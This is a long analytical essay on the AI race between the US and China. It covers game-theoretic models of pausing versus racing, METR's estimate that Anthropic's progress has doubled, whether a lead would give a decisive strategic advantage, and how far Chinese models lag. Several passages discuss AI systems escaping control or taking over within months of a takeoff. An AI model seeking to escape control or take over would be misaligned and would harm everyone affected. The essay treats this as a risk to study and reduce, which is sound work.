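- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how much luck affects who wins. When it is low, even a small lead almost guarantees victory.
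- The racing risk is the probability that a winner that raced loses control of its AI. Roussel and colleagues set it at 15 percent, while a winner that paused runs no risk.

The 15 percent is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often around 5 percent, but in a survey of over 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction.

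"Pause" has an unusual meaning in this model, because if both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, but safely. The states are therefore choosing between a careful race and a reckless one, and the follower still has some chance of winning if both pause.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a state that has paused works like adding 0.15 to a state's capability. An appendix derives four thresholds for *C*, two for each state, but two of them are enough to determine the outcome. The follower will pause alongside a leader that has paused if

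*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × *P* − 1.

The leader will pause even though the follower is racing if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

If *C* is above both thresholds, both states pause. If it is below both, both race. If it is above only the follower's threshold, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. If it is above only the leader's threshold, the leader pauses while the follower races.

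In a winner-take-all race (*W* = 1) with Δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the leader wins with probability 0.73 if both states make the same choice. The follower's threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.731 − 1, or about 2.8. The leader's is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.269 − 1, or about 4.3. Both states race if losing control is less than 2.8 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 2.8 and 4.3 the outcome depends on trust, and above 4.3 both pause. This table gives the results for other leads.

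| Lead | Both race | Depends on trust | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | *C* below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | *C* below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A smaller winner's advantage lowers every threshold. With *W* = 0.7 and a lead of 0.1, the trust range falls to between 1.7 and 2.7. More uncertainty also lowers the thresholds, because neither state can be confident that it would win by racing. Doubling σ to 0.2 puts the trust range between 1.2 and 1.4.

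The most surprising row is the last one, where the leader holds back knowing that the follower will exploit it. When *C* is 2 and both states race, the leader wins with probability 88 percent and the risk of disaster is 15 percent. If the leader pauses alone, its chance of winning falls to 62 percent, but the risk of disaster falls to about 6 percent, and the leader prefers this outcome. This is a counterexample to the objection's conclusion, because pausing makes the leader safer even though the prize is winner-take-all and the rival never reciprocates.

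### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think restraint is hopeless usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although they would rather both pause than both race. Roussel and colleagues attribute this reasoning to critics of a moratorium, including the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and races only if it expects the other to race.

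In the range where trust decides the outcome, the race is a trust dilemma. With a lead of 0.1 and *C* = 3.5, the expected payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.05, 0.20 |
| **Leader races** | 0.30, −0.41 | 0.10, −0.30 |

If the leader pauses, the follower gets 0.27 by pausing too and 0.20 by racing, so it has no incentive to exploit the pause. It would race only if it feared that the leader was racing. If *C* were 2, racing against a paused leader would give the follower 0.34, and it would race even if it were certain that the leader had paused.

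GRIT addresses this fear through an announced and verifiable step that shows the rival that the initiator is holding back. In a trust dilemma, this removes the rival's only reason to race. In a single-move prisoner's dilemma, the rival learns only that it can race unopposed, and racing remains its best reply however sincere or patient the initiator is. The payoffs above also suggest that the leader should go first. The leader does better by pausing if it sees at least a 10 percent chance that the follower will pause. The follower needs to be about 63 percent confident that the leader will pause, and the leader's move supplies that confidence.

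In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the best-known case that the race is a trust dilemma. They assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, they argue, a race could provoke a rival to attack before the leader finishes. Losing control of a system powerful enough to defeat a superpower would also be catastrophic. Even if the leader kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions. A state that takes these risks seriously should therefore prefer joint restraint to winning.

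Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification can be "far from perfect", because a state doesn't need to be certain that the other is complying, and it needs less confidence as the benefits of joint restraint grow. They also concede that a rational state may race despite the danger. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it races. A concession that lowered the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would reverse the decision, and that is much easier than making the United States certain that China will never build superintelligence.

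*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same conclusion with a simpler model. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get zero. If only one side builds it, that side either wins or causes a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is *k* times as bad as winning is good, a side whose rival has stopped will also stop when the probability of catastrophe is above 1/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if the two are equally large. A commenter questioned the ratio of nine, noting that for an individual leader, winning might mean escaping death from old age.

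In that model, the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model *W* matters a great deal. The difference comes from whether a joint pause stops development. If it does, neither side can lose to the other while both pause. If superintelligence arrives anyway, the follower will probably lose even when everyone behaves well, and recklessness is its best chance of avoiding that. So a moratorium that stops development is easier to sustain than an agreement to go on carefully, provided each side can tell that the other has stopped.

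Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, take neither side. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give the first country to develop such AI a payoff *A* and the second country *B*, and charge both a cost *c* if either one accelerates. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

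(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Otherwise it is a trust dilemma, which they call a coordination game. For example, with *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the left side is 2. A shared cost of 3 then makes it a trust dilemma, and a cost of 1 makes it a prisoner's dilemma. If *B* rises to 8, the left side falls to 0.5 and either cost makes it a trust dilemma.

The two camps therefore disagree mostly about how governments estimate the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman show that believers in a decisive military advantage should also expect large dangers from a race, but not that a government will rate those dangers highly enough to hold back. A concession may still help in a prisoner's dilemma if it changes the payoffs. A believable promise to share the benefits raises *B*, and evidence that current systems are hard to control raises the *c* that the rival perceives. Either could change the game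 so that the rival reciprocates later GRIT steps.

### Where the assumptions matter

The models by Roussel and colleagues and by the RAND researchers have only two players, and extra competitors generally make restraint harder. In Armstrong and colleagues' winner-take-all example with public capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 42 to 67 percent. In Han and colleagues' short race, the range of conditions in which safe behaviour spreads by itself disappears as the number of players grows. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching their goal has negative expected value for them. They also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. A third party can also spoil a GRIT exchange that both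 main rivals want, much as France tested its first bomb while the three existing nuclear powers were observing a testing moratorium.

GRIT also consists of many small steps, while Roussel and colleagues model a single choice between racing and pausing. They suggest that continuing with more safety might be rational in very specific circumstances, but they have not modelled this middle option. Abraham and colleagues let countries choose again each round until the technology arrives and ends the game. Countries can then sustain restraint even when the one-off temptation to accelerate exceeds the shared loss, as long as they gain enough from restraint along the way. The gain they need grows as the technology gets closer. If the chance of arrival in each round rises from 10 to 50 percent, offsetting the same temptation takes nine times as large a gain per round. This agrees with Han and colleagues'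 result, and it means that a series of GRIT steps is much more likely to succeed if it starts early.

All these models fix the value of winning before the race begins, but a follower that can easily copy the leader's work loses less by coming second. In the worked example with a lead of 0.1, reducing *W* from 1 to 0.3 lowers the follower's threshold from 2.8 to about 0.14. A joint pause would then be stable if losing control were at least about a seventh as bad as a safe win is good. The objection depends more on the fixed prize than on any other assumption in these models, so evidence on whether a lead would be decisive matters a great deal. The models also don't include calendar time, so a lead of 0.1 can't be converted into months without a separate model of how fast AI improves.

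The optimistic results depend mostly on the assumption that rivals would share a catastrophe. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a race game could create conditions for cooperation. But rivals also have to agree about the danger. In the same worked example, suppose the leader thinks *C* is 5 and the follower thinks it is 1. The leader will pause and the follower will race, whatever the other does. If the leader is wrong about *C*, it has given up much of its chance of winning for nothing. If it is right, its pause still reduces the risk, but the follower may win recklessly.

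Roussel and colleagues leave such differences in belief for future work, but they argue that governments' and the public's estimates of *C* are rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the UK's AI safety summit in 2023. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, so it is of little help in predicting how a Chinese government that considered itself behind would weigh the risk of disaster against the chance to catch up. In their model, the follower's estimate determines whether a joint pause is stable.

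### How people play the game

Real decision-makers may not calculate like the players in these models. To test this, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of Han and colleagues' race for money in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The analysis covers 338 online participants, matched in pairs. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead won a prize but could lose all earnings. The probability of that loss rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

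The results did not support the researchers' predictions that there would be less unsafe play when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would matter. The rival's behaviour mattered more. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead.

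These patterns come from exploratory analyses run after the main predictions had failed. In the type of regression the researchers had planned, the effect of the rival's last move was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. The risk was also private, with a reckless winner harming only itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would treat a shared catastrophe. Language models are not an obvious substitute for human players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had several models play the same game and found that those with similar overall rates of unsafe play could react quite differently to a rival.

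If the human results are right, they are encouraging about a leader's first concession but less so about continued ones. People did respond in kind, and being ahead made restraint easier. But a leader whose concessions go unanswered gradually loses its lead, and then becomes the player under the most pressure to take risks.

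## Whether a lead in AI would be decisive

In the race models, restraint looks most dangerous when the loser gets nothing. Real rivals would face that payoff only if the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage. Under the definition used in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), such an advantage must extend "across all levers of power" and last indefinitely. A country that only becomes richer or better armed than its rival falls well short of this.

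The usual argument that AI could produce such an advantage has four steps:

1. AI systems do more and more of the work of AI research, so AI improves faster.
2. The leader gets this boost before the follower does, and a small lead becomes a large one.
3. The leader's better AI produces weapons, cyberattacks or economic power that the follower cannot answer.
4. The leader uses these before the follower catches up, and makes its position permanent.

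The evidence is good for the first step and gets thinner after that.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5 by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed some fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

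The main measurement is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR settled on "around twice" and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

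Outsiders cannot check that guess. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. The remaining public evidence is mostly benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, and many of those benchmarks are close to saturated.

Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that it was plausible the true figure exceeded 2, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, a doubling of the earlier pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating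 AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that the company has already crossed that threshold.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains that a doubling of overall progress implies a much bigger change in the research itself. AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms, and only the algorithms have sped up. If each used to supply half of the progress, algorithmic progress has to triple to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If computing power supplied a third, algorithmic progress has to rise 2.5 times. Algorithmic progress depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times needs 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra's rough estimate for today is 10 times as much, because easy discoveries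 run out sooner when research goes faster.

Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring, no matter how many people it added. If that is right, a follower without comparable AI could not get the same speedup by hiring either.

AI still does less well at work that requires judgement. METR published newer measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The length of task that AI can complete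 with 80 percent reliability, as extrapolated from benchmarks, is 33 times what OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times what Google observes. These findings are compatible with a doubling of progress, since Anthropic's researchers can supply the judgement themselves, but they make it less likely that the researchers will soon be unnecessary.

Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends on how strongly each improvement feeds back into AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Suppose that each unit of improvement leads to *k* further units after one pass through the loop. If *k* is 0.5, the improvements shrink and add up to twice the original one. If *k* stays above 1, each improvement is larger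 than the last, and the result is an intelligence explosion. Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first link look much stronger than expected. They also rule out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would have prevented any large speed-up, though that shortage could still limit progress later. Davidson concludes that an explosion is now more likely but "still could go either way".

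Forecasters disagree less than the tone of their debate suggests. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil sees around a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. Even Erdil's estimate is too high to ignore when deciding whether to give up a lead.

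### From faster research to a wider lead

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so its estimate measures Anthropic's speed rather than its lead over competitors. If a follower reaches every stage exactly six months after the leader (an illustrative figure), it stays six months behind however fast both are moving. But the leader's advantage at any moment is the progress it made in the last six months, and at double speed that equals a year of progress at the old pace. A one-month pause would also forgo more, about two months of progress at the old pace.

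The lead will also widen in time only if something stops the follower from accelerating in the same way. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a pair of scenarios for competition with China, identifies the follower's limited computing power as that obstacle. It says that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", because more computing power allows more experiments, which yield better algorithms. As AI takes over more of the research, developers with more computing power can also run more of the AI doing that research. The company cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

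In the first scenario, the United States tightens export controls and blocks distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Anthropic thinks these measures might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that democracies would then set the rules for AI. In the second, the United States leaves the loopholes open, Chinese companies catch up or move ahead, and authoritarian governments shape the norms and automate repression.

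Anthropic also expects AI to change the military balance. It says that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and combines software vulnerabilities on its own, China could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. A Chinese analyst wrote in response to the model that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun.

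Mythos Preview is better evidence that a lead is valuable than that it lasts. The model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, and a rival that builds a similar model later can't exploit a bug that someone has already fixed. A head start in cyberattack is therefore worth most to a side that uses it at once. In Anthropic's scenarios, the prize is the power to set norms and resist coercion, which is much less than a decisive strategic advantage. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to want other evidence for its argument.

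Takeoff is the transition from AI that automates its own engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Some of those who expect the fastest takeoff doubt that any country would control the resulting AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. A very rapid takeoff makes a lead more valuable if the leader can control its AI, but it also leaves the leader less time to learn how to control it.

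### What disarming a nuclear power would require

A country with a secure second strike can punish anyone who tries to impose terms on it. To gain a decisive strategic advantage over China or Russia, the United States would therefore have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept. Patell and Guest, citing Coates, Mitre and colleagues, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani, say this requires a whole set of demanding technical conditions to hold. Coates concludes that those conditions make a decisive advantage unlikely even if only one country had powerful AI.

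*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists the capabilities that worry people: AI might let the leader locate and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or it might make a leak-proof missile defence possible.

Suppose a rival has 600 warheads (an illustrative figure). If the leader destroyed 90 percent of them before launch and shot down 90 percent of the rest, six would still arrive. That is far below McNamara's standard for deterring the Soviet Union, but the prospect of losing six cities would deter most governments from starting a war. To have a 90 percent chance that no warhead arrived, the leader would need about a 99.98 percent chance of destroying or intercepting each one.

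That last figure assumes that the warheads succeed or fail independently. A cyberattack on the rival's command system might disable its whole force at once, which is probably the most plausible route to a disarming strike. But the whole attack could also fail at once, because a single undiscovered backup channel could leave the entire force usable. The attacker could not rehearse the operation against the real system to check for one.

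The rival would also adapt. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat these approaches, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. They are less sure, and suggest that asking whether superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. That is a fair warning against confidence in either direction, and it gives no reason to think that a disarming capability would appear during the particular months in which the leader was ahead.

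Nuclear deterrence has limits, because a government could credibly threaten nuclear retaliation for an invasion but not for a hacked power company or a lost export market. Nuclear weapons protect a country's survival much better than its influence, so a country behind in AI could lose a great deal to the leader even if the leader never came close to disarming it. In the race models, that would put *W*, the winner's advantage, below 1 but well above 0.

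### Slow adoption and fast copying

New ideas must be turned into equipment before they can disarm a rival. Rendall and colleagues credit Fearon and Paul Scharre with the point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement, production and integration. Anthropic replies that a government can field a new AI capability in targeting or in finding vulnerabilities in "weeks, not years". Both are probably right about different capabilities, since new software can spread through existing computers and drones in weeks, whereas a new network of undersea sensors needs ships and factories.

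Much of the dispute is over how much AI could speed up the physical work. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect human-level AI soon but expect it to change the physical world slowly. Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by how many years of ordinary progress in fields such as materials and robotics would fit into one calendar year. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that, if AI keeps scaling, there is likely to be a century of technological progress in a decade, or an average of ten years of progress per calendar year.

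Even that pace need not give the leader a usable opening. Say that a missile defence would take 15 years at the ordinary pace, and so 18 months at ten times the pace. The follower, working with AI of the same quality as soon as it gets it, needs 12 months to build a countermeasure. If it knows what the leader is building, the leader's window is

lead + time to build the countermeasure − time to build the weapon.

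| Lead | Window in which the weapon works |
|---|---|
| 6 months | None |
| 12 months | 6 months |
| 24 months | 18 months |

The build times are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A short lead gives no window when countermeasures are sufficiently quicker to build than weapons. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for could give a substantial window, and secrecy would lengthen it because the follower would start building countermeasures later.

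The leader would also have to be willing to use its advantage before rivals caught up. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not impose its terms on the Soviet Union or stop the Soviets from building a bomb.

Rivals could also end a lead by copying the leader's work. Rendall and colleagues cite *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Anthropic's complaints about distillation partly support this, and so do its redactions from METR's report, since there would be little reason to hide research findings that rivals could not use. But the leader will already have moved beyond the stolen model, and the thief needs enough chips to run it. If the advantage comes from running huge numbers of AI researchers, a follower with the same model and a tenth of the computing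 power can run only a tenth as many. Copying is therefore a serious threat to a lead based on better ideas, but less so to one based on chips.

### Whether the race has a finish line

President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the AI Race*. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Kahl (2026) argues that there are several contests rather than one race with a single winner. Countries compete over the best models, over chips and data centres, over whose technology and standards the world uses, and over putting AI into robots, factories and weapons. American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 percent, but China could still do better than the United States at spreading cheap models abroad and building AI into machines. Kahl thinks the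 most plausible outcome is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with each country ahead in some fields.

If the two countries want different things from AI, a country gives up less by making a concession in one contest. An American company that delayed a stronger model would not lose ground in robotics as a result. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But a government that comes to believe a lead in AI would be decisive has a strong reason to change its aims.

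Anthropic's view on this question is closer to Kahl's than one would expect from its policy recommendations. It also says the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line, and lists domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience as areas of competition alongside model intelligence. Unlike Kahl, it ranks intelligence first, because it expects better models to speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, and so widen the lead in everything else.

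The disagreement is mostly about how much a lead in AI models spills over into other fields. Kahl's separate contests stay separate only while having the best model does not help much with designing robots or chips. METR's assessment, which came ten months after Kahl wrote in January 2026, is evidence of strong spillover into AI research, where experiments are digital and quick. Robotics and chip manufacturing involve slower physical tests, so spillover there should take longer. For the next few years, Kahl's view seems more likely to hold for those two fields than for software.

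### What a rival's fear can do

A rival may believe a decisive advantage is possible even if it isn't. Such a rival would most fear what Patell and Guest call "trampling", the use of a decisive advantage to destroy it as a state. Rather than accept that, it might attack preventively while it still could.

The logic is easy to write down. Let *D* be the rival's loss from being trampled, *p* the probability it assigns to this, *K* the cost of attacking and *q* the chance that an attack would prevent the danger. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pD*. Attacking costs *K* + (1 − *q*)*pD*. The rival therefore gains by attacking if

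*p* × *q* > *K*/*D*.

Patell and Guest point out that a rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would use one to trample others. *p* is the product of the rival's confidence in all three. If it is 60 percent confident in each, *p* is about 22 percent. With *q* at one half and *K* at a tenth of *D*, the threshold for attacking is 20 percent, so the rival attacks. If a visible slowdown reduced its confidence that the United States is on track from 60 to 50 percent, *p* would fall to 18 percent and the rival would hold back. These numbers are made up, but they show how a modest concession could prevent an attack without removing the rival's fear.

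They also show why many analysts think preventive war is unlikely. A nuclear war could harm the rival nearly as much as being trampled would. That would put *K*/*D* close to 1 and make an attack pointless unless the rival was almost certain both that the danger was real and that attacking would remove it. Covert sabotage of data centres would harm the rival much less and is easier to imagine. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of estimates of how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

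Rendall and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. Policymakers who have never seen superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and an attack might fail to eliminate a rival's AI programme. They still think a government might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if the other side's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the risk of war because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of conflict between the United States and China.

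A leader that openly speeds up raises *p* by showing that it is close and intends to win. Disclosure can also raise *p*. METR's report provided the kind of openness Amodei had promised, but it also revealed to Beijing that an American company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. An inspection would be more reassuring if it confirmed limits on how Anthropic used that speed instead of only measuring it.

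Alarmed governments would more likely respond by racing faster. Patell and Guest warn that governments afraid of an American breakthrough might develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep pace. If such a government lost control of its AI, the United States would be harmed too, so by speeding up, the leader can increase the danger from its rival's AI as well as its own.

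## How long a leader can slow down before it is overtaken

A leader that slows down alone shrinks its lead. How long it can slow down before a follower overtakes it depends on the size of the lead and on how much of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The research group Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap between American and Chinese models. American developers have built every model at the top of its Capabilities Index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. In spring 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, ran its own tests and estimated that DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind. Its nine benchmarks covered hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Two of them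 used unpublished questions, so developers could not have trained on them.

In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which seemed to contradict these estimates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a text ranking by Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, while costing 40 percent less. However, Fable 5 had already replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's best model in June. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

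Some of the variation comes from how the lag is measured. Developers release models only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model seldom exactly matches the score of an earlier American one. Suppose a Chinese model released in December scores between an American model from May and one from August. Counting from May gives a lag of seven months, which is too long, and counting from August gives four, which is too short. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth curves to both countries' scores and measure the time between the curves.

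Other estimates give the gap as a percentage, and a gap of 3 percent can still mean several months. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October and called that the lowest on record. GPT-5.2 scores 152 on Epoch's index, so 3 percent would be about 4.6 points. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gain of 4.6 points takes about four months.

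The number of months that a lead of a given number of points represents can also change. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been 8 points and four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be seven months. Either the best models have recently been improving at closer to 24 points a year, which would fit METR's evidence of acceleration, or the timing of releases has distorted the comparison. All these estimates leave out models that developers keep for internal use.

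### How much of the progress is copied

In the December LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that a government considering a slowdown should ask what the gap would become if it slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own computing power, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, espionage, help from American models and, above all, distillation of those models' outputs. If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would gradually gain less from distillation.

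Nobody has measured the two parts, and experts disagree about them. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have stayed close through talent, gaps in export controls and large-scale distillation. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that distillation is a serious problem but does not fully explain Chinese progress (Chan 2026). He argued that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese developers have published real innovations, such as a DeepSeek design that reduces the computing power and memory a model needs.

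The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI, a Chinese developer, missed its November date for a new flagship model. An anonymous source blamed this partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation. On November 19, the US government also began to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

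One late model is weak evidence. In the same week, Z.AI released a smaller model that the company says matches models about three to four times its size, which supports Chan's view that Chinese developers can also find improvements themselves. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that the growing use of distillation could undercut chip controls, so distillation and chips are also partly substitutes.

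If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, the United States could stop for longer before China caught up. Yet people who believe in this dependence usually want the United States to press its advantage. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* relies on this dependence in estimating the catch-up time, which is how long China would need to draw level if the United States halted. It estimates a catch-up time of about a year, compared with a raw lead (the time since the United States was where China is now) of four to eight months.

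### A model of the leader and the follower

In November 2026 the economist Li Gan turned that estimate into a full model. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the treatment of a single developer in an earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by adding a foreign follower. The model covers the takeoff period, from automated AI engineering to AI better than any human expert, and has five parts:

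1. **Computing power.** The leader's stock of chips, *K*, doubles every six months whether or not it is slowing down. At full speed, the leader spends 50 percent of its computing power on making models more capable (its research share, *x*), 5 percent on safety research and the rest on serving customers.
2. **Capability.** An index *F* runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. It rises at the rate φ(*F*) × √(*xK*), so quadrupling the computing power for research doubles the speed. The term φ(*F*) represents AI's help with AI research, and it grows tenfold over the period.
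3. **Safety knowledge.** Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, that also protects later and stronger models. A year of it at the usual 5 percent reduces every later danger by 64 percent.
4. **Hazard.** The chance of catastrophe in a given month is roughly [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*). The first term is the danger of having a model of that capability at all, and the second is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet.
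5. **The follower.** It starts six months behind and never slows down. Its speed is its own research plus δ × (the leader's capability − its own). That second term is diffusion, or learning from the leader. The follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

In the model, covering the capability index at full speed takes 18 months, about 15 for the first half and three for the second. Gan also places three quarters of the leader's danger in those last three months.

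The 18-month takeoff period and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe for a leader at full speed are assumptions Gan took from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about them. In the same example, the group supposed that good regulation could reduce the risk to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would achieve that reduction. The model therefore assumes that a pause would make AI safer, and it can show only how much of that benefit would survive competition with a follower.

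### Why a stopped leader has more time than its lead

In the nuclear inequality, the rival gained on the initiator at a constant rate *g*. Here the rate falls as the follower catches up, because it has less left to learn from the leader.

Suppose the leader stops when the gap in capability is *G*₀. The follower's own research moves it forward at a steady speed *a*, and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. The gap therefore shrinks at the rate *a* + δ*G*. This is fast at first, but near the end only *a* is left. Solving for the time at which the gap reaches zero gives

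catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* = δ*G*₀/*a*.

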